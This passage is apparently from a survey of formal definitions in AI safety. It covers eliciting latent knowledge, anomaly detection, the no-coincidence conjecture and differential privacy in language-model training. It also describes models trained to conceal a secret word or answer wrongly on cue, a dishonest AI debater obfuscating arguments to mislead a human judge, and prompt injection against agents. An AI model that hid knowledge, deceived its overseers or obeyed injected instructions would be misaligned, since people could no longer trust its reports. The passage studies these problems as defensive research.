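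ARC suggests we could define "the diamond has not been stolen" as "the diamond stays on camera for the normal reason." This is the closest ARC has come to defining the fact the owner wants to know. With this definition, the owner would not need a reporter or a definition of knowledge, but would need a definition of "explanation" and a test of whether an explanation covers a new case.

Three reasons why the diamond appears on camera illustrate ARC's proposed test. In 95% of the training cases nobody tries to steal it, in 4.95% a lock stops the thief, and in 0.05% someone tampers with the camera. The owner can't tell which reasons are bad, but believes that the bad ones account for at most 0.1% of cases. Any set of reasons that covers at least 99.9% of cases could then be the full set of good ones. The test treats a new picture as suspicious if some such set fails to explain it. Without tampering,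 the other two reasons still cover 99.95% of cases, so a picture that results from tampering is suspicious. Without the lock, the other two cover only 95.05%, so a picture from a night when the lock worked passes.

If thieves were so rare that the lock accounted for only 0.02% of the training cases, the test would flag the lock too. More generally, it may flag a clever new defence along with a tampered camera, although the owner wanted an AI system partly for its clever defences. ARC has a tentative remedy that uses two sensors, such as the camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. An uneventful night and a successful defence both affect the sensors through the same fact, that the diamond is in place. Tampering affects them some other way, so the test could look for the point where the sensors' normal causes meet. ARC set this idea aside until it had a better account of explanations.

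Even a good definition of explanation might not be enough. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* gives reasons to think that two quite different mechanisms could in theory be intractable to tell apart. That would undermine this plan and many other approaches to alignment.

### Estimating without proof

Nobody can expect to prove why a large network behaves as it does, so ARC looked for something weaker than a proof. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) introduced the heuristic estimator, an efficient program that takes a formal description of a quantity and any number of arguments about it, and returns a best guess of the quantity's value. Unlike a proof checker, which gives no verdict until it receives a valid proof, a heuristic estimator always gives an answer and revises it as more arguments arrive.

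The arguments rely on the presumption of independence. If we know nothing about how X and Y are related, we estimate the average of XY as the average of X times the average of Y. The following small circuit, with three random input bits z₁, z₂ and z₃, gives the same figures as an example in the paper.

- s is 1 if z₁ and z₃ differ.
- a is 1 if s is 1 and at least one of z₁ and z₂ is 1.
- b is 1 if s is 1 and at least one of z₂ and z₃ is 1.
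- The output is 1 if a and b differ.

The bit s is 1 half the time, and at least one of two random bits is 1 three-quarters of the time, so the presumption gives a and b a probability of ½ × ¾ = 3/8 each. If a and b were independent, they would differ with probability 3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8 = 30/64, or about 47%. The true figure is 25%, because the output is 1 only for the inputs 100 and 001. The estimate is too high because a and b share inputs. Given the argument that a and b are both 1 in a quarter of cases, the estimate becomes 3/8 + 3/8 − 2 × 1/4 = 1/4, which is correct.

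Eight inputs are easy to check one by one, but heuristic estimates are more useful for rare events in large circuits. Distinguishing a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² by running a circuit on random inputs would take about 2²⁵⁶ runs. Sampling also doesn't explain its result, and mechanistic anomaly detection needs an explanation.

Heuristic estimates can assign high confidence to a false conclusion. Treating "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent predicts infinitely many such pairs, which most mathematicians believe is correct. The same reasoning also predicts infinitely many prime pairs x and x + 1, which is wrong because one of the two numbers is always even.

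Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have. For example, its estimate for a sum should equal the sum of its estimates, it should accept any statement that has a proof, and irrelevant arguments should not change its answers. In 2022 they knew of no estimator with all six. Their best candidate, cumulant propagation, follows averages and selected correlations through a calculation and treats the rest as zero. If five quantities y₁ to y₅ each have variance 1, neighbouring ones have covariance 0.9, and nobody has calculated the other covariances, the method estimates the variance of y₁ − y₂ + y₃ − y₄ + y₅ as 5 − 7.2 = −2.2, which is impossible because a variance cannot be negative.

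Even a better formula may not stop someone from misleading people by choosing which true arguments to share. Suppose 100 numbers, each +1 or −1, sum to 0. Someone who reveals only the fifty +1s moves a reasonable estimate of the sum from 0 to 50, even though every argument they gave was true. Christiano and colleagues also show that hearing from a second person who argues the other way doesn't always help. They conclude that people must be careful with estimates based on untrusted arguments, though they think the worst cases may be limited to badly behaved quantities. By contrast, a cryptographic definition is supposed to hold whatever the adversary does.

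ARC's *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) develops a further requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with ARC's Mark Xu, said the aim of this line of research was to make it possible to define "mechanistic anomalies" mathematically.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

The plan assumes that a network's surprising behaviour always has an explanation. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) turned a version of this assumption into a mathematical conjecture in *A computational no-coincidence principle*. The conjecture is based on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's informal principle that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics happens for a reason. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s, we would expect somebody to be able to explain why.

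ARC's version concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate gives different outputs for different inputs. Let C be a reversible circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. C has the property P if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, which receives C and a string of advice π, such that:

- for every C with the property P, some π of length polynomial in the size of C makes V accept;
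- for 99% of random reversible circuits C, no such π makes V accept.

It would be an outrageous coincidence for a random circuit to have P. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has roughly a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. We would expect about 1,024 such cases, and the chance of none at all is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. These figures treat random reversible circuits as random permutations, which is a conjecture. A circuit that flips every bit has P for an obvious reason, and the advice would contain that reason.

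This was ARC's third attempt. The first used ordinary circuits that output 1 on every input, but V could recognise them without any advice by trying a few random inputs. Many random ordinary circuits also give the same output on every input, so the coincidence wasn't surprising. ARC next considered circuits that never output a string of zeros, which V could not recognise by sampling, but random circuits still did not behave like random functions. Reversible circuits seem to avoid both problems.

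To refute the conjecture, someone would have to prove that every efficient V that accepts all circuits with P, given suitable advice, also accepts more than 1% of random ones. Such a proof would almost certainly settle a famous open question as well. If NP = coNP, every circuit with P has a short proof of that fact, and V could simply check the proof. It would then accept hardly any random circuits, because hardly any have P. An outright refutation would therefore show that NP ≠ coNP. (This relies on P being rare in random circuits, which Hilton called very likely in reply to a reader.)

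A refutation that relies on a hardness assumption is more realistic, but ordinary cryptographic hiding would not be enough. Even if someone could produce circuits with P that look random to every efficient algorithm, the advice could include the secret numbers used to build each circuit, and V could use them to repeat the construction. A refuter would need circuits for which P has no short explanation, even for someone who knows how they were made.

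Nobody appears to have proved or refuted the conjecture. ARC wrote that a refutation might make it lose faith that neural networks are explainable and change its research direction. A proof would not show that they are explainable, because V might work with advice that doesn't describe the circuit's structure. ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics. A follow-up, *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, proves that under a plausible extra assumption the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself.

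### Estimating better than sampling

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reorganised its work around a more testable claim, the matching sampling principle, which it described in *Competing with sampling*. The principle holds that for any type of network there is an estimator that uses a short explanation of the network to predict its average output. The estimator should be at least as accurate as running the network on random inputs for a similar amount of time.

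ARC wants this because catastrophic outputs may be too rare for sampling to find. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to estimate the overall risk. Someone who knew the three conditions could estimate each probability separately, using about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

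The principle requires the estimator to be "mechanistic", meaning roughly that it must work from the network's structure and never assume that unseen cases resemble seen ones. If the network outputs 1 on all 100 of the n-bit inputs the estimator tries, and the estimator has no explanation for this, it should estimate the average as 100/2ⁿ, whereas sampling would give 1. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". The first draft of the principle also had a loophole, since the "explanation" could simply state the answer. ARC now requires the estimator to do well on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network.

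The clearest result so far is *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026). It gives theoretical and experimental evidence that, for a standard type of network with very wide layers, a method that uses no samples is substantially more efficient than sampling. But these networks are untrained, with random weights, so they have no latent knowledge to elicit.

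The formal statements from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) concern whether explanations exist and what one can calculate from them. Only mechanistic anomaly detection addresses whether the diamond is really there, and it has no formal statement. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, written about a year after the matching sampling principle, an ARC researcher acknowledged that nobody had turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined conjecture or given serious evidence for it, and that he couldn't say how it would work. Many of his colleagues were still optimistic, but the idea had mostly been deprioritized.

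### Probes for truth

Experimenters have tried to extract knowledge from real models without a general definition. One approach uses a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. In 2022 Collin Burns and others proposed a way to train probes without labelled answers, called Contrast-Consistent Search. They turn each yes-or-no question into two statements, one answering "yes" and the other "no", and the probe gives each a probability of being true, p₁ and p₂. Training minimises

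(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)².

The first term is small when the probabilities add up to 1, and the second discourages the probe from giving both a probability of one half. For p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.2, the total is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The method needs no answers from people, so it seems suited to questions that people can't check.

However, many things other than truth satisfy the formula. Suppose half the questions end in "banana". A probe that answers "yes" to those questions and "no" to the rest has zero loss, whatever the correct answers are. Sebastian Farquhar and others at Google DeepMind found in 2023 that this happens in practice. When they added irrelevant words to questions at random, the probes often detected the words instead of the truth. Probes could also pick up the opinion of a character mentioned in the prompt. What a human would believe is as consistent as the truth, so the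 formula doesn't favour the direct translator over the human simulator.

### Models with a marked wrong answer

Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, instead trained "quirky" models that give unreliable answers on cue. According to the group's *MAD research update*, the models answered as accurately as possible when a prompt began with "Alice:", but used a rule that was only sometimes right when it began with "Bob:". Researchers could then test whether a method recovers the accurate answer when the model is imitating Bob, or at least detects the change.

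EleutherAI tested many anomaly detectors on such models in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025). Each detector learned what the model's internal activity looks like in trusted conditions, then flagged inputs that produced substantially different activity. Some detectors worked very well on some tasks, but none worked well on all of them. The paper suggests that the detectors may be useful in low-stakes settings, but not yet in high-stakes ones.

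These experiments leave out much of the 2021 problem. The researchers knew the correct answers, chose the wrong rule, and marked it with a name. A detector can succeed by detecting that the model has switched between two modes, without identifying which answers are true. The predictor in the vault example has no second mode and forecasts the video in the same way whether or not the diamond is there.

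### Extracting a planted secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, tested whether they could extract a specific fact a model was hiding. They trained 20 copies of Gemma 2, a language model with 9 billion weights, to play a guessing game. Each copy gave hints about its own secret word but never stated it or confirmed a correct guess. The word never appeared in the training conversations or the prompt, so the model had to infer it from the example hints.

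Some of their methods used only the model's outputs. In one, they wrote the beginning of a reply, such as "My secret word is", and let the model finish it. Two others used the model's internal activity at layer 32. The logit lens converts activity in an intermediate layer into probabilities for the next token, as though that layer were the last. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits the activity into features, many of which match recognisable concepts. The table gives the share of models for which a method found the word in at least one of ten attempts.

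| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| Asking directly | 0% |
| Prompts designed to trick the model | 17.5% |
| Starting the model's reply, before any game | 15% |
| Starting the model's reply, after three turns of the game | 70% |
| Second model guesses from the hints | 95% |
| Logit lens, one guess per attempt | 35% |
| Logit lens, five guesses per attempt | 75% |
| Sparse autoencoder, one guess per attempt | 35% |
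| Sparse autoencoder, five guesses per attempt | 55% |

The logit lens's 75% is not directly comparable with the 70% from starting the model's reply, because the logit lens was allowed up to 50 guesses instead of ten. Cywiński and colleagues also chose layer 32 because the secret words often showed up there, and an investigator who didn't know any of the words could not have chosen it that way. They put little weight on the 95%, since the model was supposed to give helpful hints, which a model hiding a harmful goal would not do. AuditBench also showed no clear advantage from looking inside the model.

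A secret word is an easy kind of latent knowledge to extract. It is a single token that people already understand, and the experimenters could check each guess against the word they had chosen. The owner of the vault cannot check answers this way. If one method gives the answer that the diamond is safe and another that it is gone, both answers make sense, and the camera shows the diamond in place either way.

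Experimenters could get closer to the original problem by hiding the answers from the people or programs that train the reporter and using them only for scoring. ARC proposed a small grid world in which a robot pushes rocks and a diamond around while a robber tries to take the diamond. A predictor forecasts only the readings from cameras and a pressure plate, and a second program must work out whether the diamond stayed in place. Experimenters can check its answer against the grid. ARC expected this task to be easy, because in such a simple world there is little reason for a human simulator to be easier to learn than a direct translator. It also judged that existing models posed hard problems for anomaly detection but no hard instances of eliciting latent knowledge.

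## Why did machine learning adopt differential privacy?

Latent knowledge still has no formal definition, but privacy has had one since 2006, and companies now train language models to meet it. This definition, differential privacy, limits how much any one record can affect a computation's published output. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it, working as cryptographers do. In *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, Dwork and Naor (2010) ask the usual cryptographic questions about the attacker's power and what counts as a break. They also ask what the attacker can learn elsewhere, for instance from newspapers or medical studies.

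### Anonymised tables and noisy statistics

Hospitals and other data holders used to protect people by deleting names. In the 1990s Latanya Sweeney showed how weak this protection was when she identified the governor of Massachusetts in hospital data by matching birth dates, sexes and postcodes to a voter list. One response was k-anonymity, which requires at least k records in a published table to share each combination of such details. But an attacker who knows that a neighbour is one of ten matching patients still learns the diagnosis if all ten have the same disease. If the neighbour also visited a second hospital, the attacker can compare the two tables and may find only one disease that appears in both groups. In the 2006 paper *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, Dwork, McSherry and colleagues call k-anonymity "syntactic" because it describes the form of a table,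 not what someone can infer from it.

Publishing only statistics is not safe either. *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* (Dinur and Nissim, 2003) studies a database with one secret bit per person. The attacker can ask how many people in any group have a 1, and each answer is off by at most E.

An attacker with unlimited time can ask about every possible group, then pick any list of bits that agrees with all the answers to within E. The people to whom this list wrongly gives a 1 have a true total of 0, so the answer for that group was at most E. The list's total for the group is within E of that answer, so the group has at most 2E people. The same argument limits the people who wrongly get a 0, so the list is wrong about at most 4E people. With 1,000 people and errors of up to 10, the attacker gets at least 960 right.

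No efficient attacker can ask about every group, but Dinur and Nissim showed that a polynomial number of questions is enough to reconstruct most of the data if the errors are well below √n, where n is the number of people. For a million people, √n is 1,000. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* credits this discovery with leading directly to differential privacy. A workable definition of privacy had to limit the total information revealed by many answers.

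### The definition

A randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for every set A of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ A] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ A] + δ.

The 2006 paper covers the case δ = 0, which it calls ε-indistinguishability.

Randomised response, a survey technique from the 1960s, is a simple example. Suppose a researcher asks people whether they have taken drugs. Each person tosses a fair coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. People who have taken drugs say "yes" with probability 3/4, and everyone else with probability 1/4. The larger probability is three times the smaller, and the same is true for "no", so the survey meets the definition with ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, and δ = 0.

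The researcher can still estimate the share p of people who have taken drugs, because a share 1/4 + p/2 will say "yes". If 350 out of 1,000 say "yes", p is about 20%, give or take 3 percentage points.

By Bayes' rule, hearing a person's answer can multiply or divide an attacker's odds by at most 3. An attacker who thought there was a 50% chance that the person had taken drugs will raise that to 75% after a "yes", and one who started at 1% will reach 2.9%. This holds whatever the attacker already knows and however much computing power they have, so the guarantee needs no hardness assumption.

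Differential privacy does not stop people from learning general facts that apply to you. Dwork and colleagues discuss a database that shows a link between smoking and heart disease. Anyone who knows that X smokes can better estimate X's risk of heart disease, but they could do so even if X's record were missing from the database.

### Why the leakage can't be negligible

A database can't publish useful results while keeping an adversary's advantage negligible, as an encryption scheme must. Suppose ε is one in a million and the database records whether each of 1,000 people has taken drugs. Changing all 1,000 records, one after another, multiplies the probability of any output by at most e^0.001, so the published results would be almost the same whether everybody had taken drugs or nobody had. Dwork and colleagues therefore leave ε as a parameter "chosen by policy".

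Differential privacy uses a ratio of probabilities because a small bound on their difference would allow some algorithms that expose somebody every time. Suppose an algorithm publishes one randomly chosen record, out of n, in full. Changing one record changes the probability of any set of outputs by at most 1/n. With δ = 0 the definition forbids this algorithm, because changing a record can make a possible output impossible. With δ = 1/n it allows the algorithm, so δ should be much smaller than 1/n.

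If people trust a central server with their answers, it can add far less noise. The server counts the "yes" answers and adds a random number y with density proportional to e^(−ε|y|), known as Laplace noise. One person can change the true count by at most 1, so the probability of publishing any particular number changes by a factor of at most e^ε. For ε = ln 3, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.3 people, compared with about 30 for randomised response among 1,000 people. In general, the noise must grow with the sensitivity of the calculation, the largest change that one record can cause.

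### Composition

If somebody answers two questions by randomised response, the ratios multiply to 9, so the values of ε add. Data holders can therefore treat ε as a budget and use part of it for each release. Further calculation on a published result cannot increase the privacy loss unless it uses the data again.

Adding up the ε values usually overstates the privacy loss. Suppose a person answers 100 related questions with ε = 0.1 each, telling the truth 52.5% of the time. The total is 10, which would let an attacker multiply the odds by 22,000. But that would require all 100 answers to be true, which has a probability of about 10⁻²⁸. Normally almost half the answers are false and cancel out most of the true ones. Calculating the full distribution of the loss shows that the answers meet the definition with ε = 5 if δ is one in a million. Programs called privacy accountants do this calculation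 for long sequences of releases.

### Training a network privately

Training a network is also a long sequence of releases, since every step uses the data again. In 2016 Martín Abadi and others at Google published differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), now the standard method. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes one round of the original version roughly as follows.

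1. Include each training example in the batch independently, with a small probability q.
2. Calculate each example's gradient separately and shrink any gradient longer than a limit C to length C. If C is 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
3. Add up these clipped gradients and add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σC to every entry of the sum.
4. Divide by the expected batch size and use the result to update the weights.

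Clipping limits how much one example can change the sum. Without it, an unusual example could have a gradient too large for any fixed amount of noise to hide. The privacy accountant calculates the total privacy loss over all rounds. The guarantee covers the final weights and any text the model later generates, because generating text doesn't use the training data again.

### The largest private models

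In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights, which was then the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy. In June 2026 *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) still used it as the example to show that the method works at production scale. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The unit of privacy, the record that may differ between the two datasets, is a sequence of 1,024 tokens.

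Each training round summed about 518,000 clipped gradients and added noise with a multiplier of σ = 0.61. An attacker who saw the noisy sum and knew the direction of one sequence's gradient would see a shift of up to 1.6 standard deviations in a round that included that sequence, so the noise alone doesn't hide it well. But the training data contained 13 trillion tokens, or about 12.7 billion sequences, so each sequence took part in only about four of the 100,000 rounds. An attacker who doesn't know which four can hardly pick out these shifts among 100,000 noisy measurements. The low ε therefore depends on the random choice of batches as well as on the noise.

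The report compares VaultGemma with a recent non-private model of the same size and with GPT-2, which dates from 2019. The scores are percentages.

| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion weights | Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | GPT-2, 1.5 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

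Google estimates that VaultGemma lags non-private models by roughly five years, which somewhat understates the gap on HellaSwag, where it does worse than GPT-2. In return, the model showed no detectable memorisation. When Google gave it 50-token openings from about a million training passages, it did not reproduce the next 50 tokens, even approximately. Every non-private Gemma model reproduced some of these continuations.

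Larger models have been fine-tuned with differential privacy, which protects only the fine-tuning data. According to *JAX-Privacy* (2026), Google has done this with models of several billion weights on thousands of machines. *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality* (2025) covers models of up to 14 billion weights, with ε between 1 and 10.

In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models still get facts right. They fine-tuned GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, then had it write articles and used another model to check its claims. On AI topics, mostly too recent for GPT-J's original training, fine-tuning without privacy raised the share of correct claims from 32.9% to 37.7%. Private fine-tuning gave 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6%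 at ε = 8, slightly below the share before fine-tuning. The gap between the non-private model and the one with ε = 16 was not statistically significant, but human checkers found a larger gap. In the better articles, the source supported 54% of the non-private model's claims and 32% of the private model's.

Ramesh and colleagues found that a private model generated wrong facts in place of rare ones, though they had expected that it might just omit the rare ones. The noise flattens the model's next-token probabilities, so wrong alternatives become more likely.

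### Measuring leakage from below

An accountant calculates an upper limit on the loss, and an attack can provide a lower limit. In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to work out whether a particular record was in the training data. The definition implies that

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ.

If an attack recognises 20% of the records used in training and wrongly flags 1% of the others, then ε must be at least ln 20, or about 3, when δ is tiny. A developer who claimed ε = 1 has made a mistake. Audits also have to allow for chance, so they run the attack many times or insert many test records at once.

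A proof about an algorithm doesn't cover mistakes in the program that runs it. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, audited 12 open-source libraries and found 13 privacy violations. Their tool runs a program on one dataset and records the noisy results, then runs it on a neighbouring dataset and substitutes the recorded results. Code that is supposed to depend only on the noisy results should behave identically in both runs, so a difference means private data has leaked into it. The tool also measures how much one record changes each calculation and compares this with the sensitivity the programmer declared.

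An audit can miss a mistake if its attack is too weak. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) tests audit methods on three deliberate errors in DP-SGD, modelled on real failures. The claimed ε was 8, but the errors raised the true value to between 12 and 22. One earlier method detected none of the errors, another detected two, and the paper's own method detected all three. An audit that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a program is correct.

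### Where the analysis and the program differ

The standard analysis assumes that each example joins each batch independently. Many programs instead shuffle the data and cut it into batches of equal size, because this is faster. Every example then takes part exactly once in each pass. With independent sampling, it takes part once on average but misses about 37% of passes, which gives an attacker less information. An ε calculated for independent sampling can therefore understate the privacy loss when the program shuffles.

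Sinha and McKenna (2025) say in *VaultGemma*, their announcement of the model, that Google first loaded the data in uniform batches, then switched to independent sampling to get the best privacy guarantee with the least noise. Independent sampling made the batches vary in size, so the program padded or trimmed them to a fixed size.

Wang, Cui and colleagues found another mismatch. Many analyses cover the noisy sum but leave out the later division by the batch size. Suppose a program uses all of its 1,000 records in every round. Removing one record changes the divisor from 1,000 to 999, which increases the noise by 0.1%. In a network with a billion weights, the attacker sees a billion samples of the noise, enough to measure its spread to within about 0.002% and easily detect the change.

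In some of their cases, an attacker who misses half of the members could have a false positive rate below 20%, although the claimed guarantee should have kept it above 40%. They also audited four private training programs, three of them based on Meta's Opacus library, on small image datasets. All four leaked more than the usual analysis allows.

How serious this is depends on which datasets count as neighbours. The 2006 definition compares datasets of equal size, so the divisor never changes and the division is harmless. The problem arises in the common variant where one dataset has an extra record. VaultGemma's accounting blanks out the record instead of removing it, which also keeps the size the same.

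### What ε leaves open

The definition doesn't specify how large ε should be. With ε = 2, an attacker who is initially 50% confident that a record was in the training data can become at most 88% confident, ignoring δ. With ε = 8 the limit is 99.97%, which is a very weak guarantee, though real attacks usually fall far short of the limit. One of the fine-tuning studies labels ε = 1 strong, 5 moderate and 10 weak, but these are conventions.

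Choosing δ is also difficult. VaultGemma's δ is slightly more than one over its number of sequences, so an algorithm that published one random sequence in full would meet the same stated guarantee. DP-SGD doesn't publish sequences, and its noise also gives guarantees with a smaller δ and a larger ε, but the published ε and δ alone don't show this.

The strength of the guarantee depends on the unit of privacy as well as on ε. VaultGemma's training data could include the same document up to seven times, though fewer than three for most sources, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate record. For a sequence with seven copies, the guaranteed limit on the ratio grows from e² (about 7) to e¹⁴ (about 1.2 million). Sinha and McKenna say that protecting each user's whole contribution would be better when it is clear which data belongs to whom. That is often unclear in web text, and the survey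 *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) notes that related records and passages make the accounting harder.

Differential privacy gives almost no protection to a secret that a hundred people mention in a hundred messages. Sinha and McKenna acknowledge that VaultGemma can generally provide information that appears in many sequences. A model has to be able to learn such information if it is to learn anything, and the definition can't distinguish the capital of France from somebody's widely repeated medical history, because it depends only on how many records contain a fact. Differential privacy also suppresses harmless facts that appear only once. Ramesh and colleagues found that a private model learned a fact only if it recurred several times in the training data, and under their stricter privacy budgets it did not learn even the most frequent facts they tested.

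### Why it transferred

Differential privacy suits machine learning because it constrains the training algorithm, not the finished network. The proof for DP-SGD relies only on the sampling, clipping and noise, so it holds for any architecture, data and loss. It doesn't require a formula for the trained weights, the requirement that keeps the white-box backdoor proofs from covering ordinary networks. Differential privacy also doesn't require a definition of a clean model, because it compares runs of the same algorithm with and without one record in the training data.

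The person running the training is also on the defender's side, and can choose an algorithm that is easy to analyse and accept some loss of quality. Snoogle, the malicious trainer in the backdoor example, would do neither. A customer who receives only a finished model can't confirm its ε from the weights, because a program with no noise could have produced the same weights. The trainer could supply a cryptographic proof that it ran the agreed program, but Cebere and colleagues point out that this wouldn't show that the program is as private as its designers claim.

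## Were these definitions refined through attack, as in cryptography?

Several of these definitions were refined through attack, usually within a few years. Most objections came from theorists examining each other's definitions and proofs, and few from attacks on working systems. AI safety via debate has been revised the most, and its first major revision began with an experiment.

### AI safety via debate

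Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems whose work they can't check directly. One system, Alice, answers a question. Another, Bob, looks for flaws in the answer, and a human judge decides who wins. The proposal borrows from interactive proofs, in which a verifier with little computing power questions a powerful prover that it doesn't trust.

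Suppose Alice reports the wrong result for a calculation of about a million steps. She has to state the intermediate result halfway through, so at least one half must contain a mistake. Bob picks a half, Alice splits it again, and after 20 rounds a single step remains for the judge to check. Irving and colleagues proved that this method lets a polynomial-time judge settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which half to pick.

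When people played the game in 2020, Barnes and Christiano fixed several problems by changing the rules, as they described in *Debate update*. But they also found that a dishonest debater can often make an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate, and they had no fix for these "obfuscated arguments".

In an example from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), a debater named Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, although it is the product of two secret 300-digit primes. She divides the possible factors into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Alice and her opponent, Bob, can quickly learn from a standard test that the number isn't prime, so both know that at least one of her ten claims is false. But to identify a false one, Bob would have to find a factor, which nobody knows how to do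 efficiently.

The 2018 debate theorem is still correct, but its game gave the honest player too much power. The 1984 encryption game had a different flaw, which was that it gave the attacker too little power.

### Three repairs

In 2023 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published doubly-efficient debate, in which an honest debater with limited computing power can always win. The debaters must write out the whole argument in steps that a human could judge, and the judge may need to check only one step. This adds the assumption that the full argument is short enough to write. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the full argument may be too long, even when an AI system can check a much shorter version. For example, an argument that splits every claim into ten parts, through eight levels, ends in 100 million statements.

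Prover–estimator debate (2025) restored the step-by-step search, but Bob now estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether his estimate is too high or too low.

Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims that must all hold, exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true and rates the overall claim as false. If Alice picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 when it is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. On average she gains nothing, so obfuscation no longer helps her. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find estimates that Alice can't distinguish from the truth on average. This is a form of computational indistinguishability, with Alice as the one trying to tell the two apart. Bob needs more computation than Alice, by a factor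 that includes 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is about a billion when q is 10.

The added assumption is stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. If two-thirds of a large set of studies support a drug and the conclusion needs only a majority, ρ is 4. If ten subclaims must all hold, ρ is 10, because each could be wrong 10% of the time, with a different one wrong each time, so that the conclusion always fails. Without stability, a dishonest Bob can defeat a correct argument by casting a little doubt on every step. Incorrect arguments still lose on average, so instability makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. Alice must also be able to answer every subclaim herself.

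The first version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. That definition limited changes in the conditional probabilities of subclaims, meaning their probabilities given other answers, while the corrected definition limits their overall probabilities. Three researchers who were not among the original authors found and fixed the error, and they are co-authors on the July 2026 version.

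Those three and Brown-Cohen then replaced the protocol. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Bob can win at once by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to single errors. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument. Suppose Alice falsely claims that most of 99 papers support a conclusion, and says that 66 do. At least 17 of those 66 must be wrong, so Bob's random pick lands on a false subclaim about 26% of the time. If each paper's claim depends in the same way on 99 subclaims, and each of those on 99 more, Bob has about a 1.7% chance of catching her in one debate. Over about 270 debates his chance rises to 99%, whereas checking everything would take 970,299 judgments. If she had claimed only 50 papers, a single error would reverse the conclusion, and Bob could have objected that her argument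 was too sensitive.

The new protocol covers the same arguments as prover–estimator debate, the 2025 protocol, but its guarantees hold for each question rather than only on average over questions. Honest play is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, while in the 2025 protocol Bob's winning strategy depended on Alice's.

Li and colleagues also prove that, with d levels of subclaims, any protocol that can only question the human judge needs on the order of ρᵈ questions, which their protocol matches up to a logarithmic factor. To beat this bound, researchers would have to stop treating human judgment as a black box, and it is hard to see how they could, since nobody can read the "code" of a person's judgment.

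The replies suggest that the original objection hasn't gone away. Beth Barnes, commenting on the announcement *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), praised the technical work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. A self-described outsider raised another difficulty in *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*. One way to make an argument stable is to support each subclaim with several independent pieces of evidence and take a majority vote. But ten studies that share one flawed dataset are barely better than one, and the judge can't verify that the evidence is independent. The 2025 paper had already listed this as an open problem.

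### Security games for AI agents

Researchers have also started writing security games for agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email and web browsers. The main threat is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page and the model follows them as if they came from the user.

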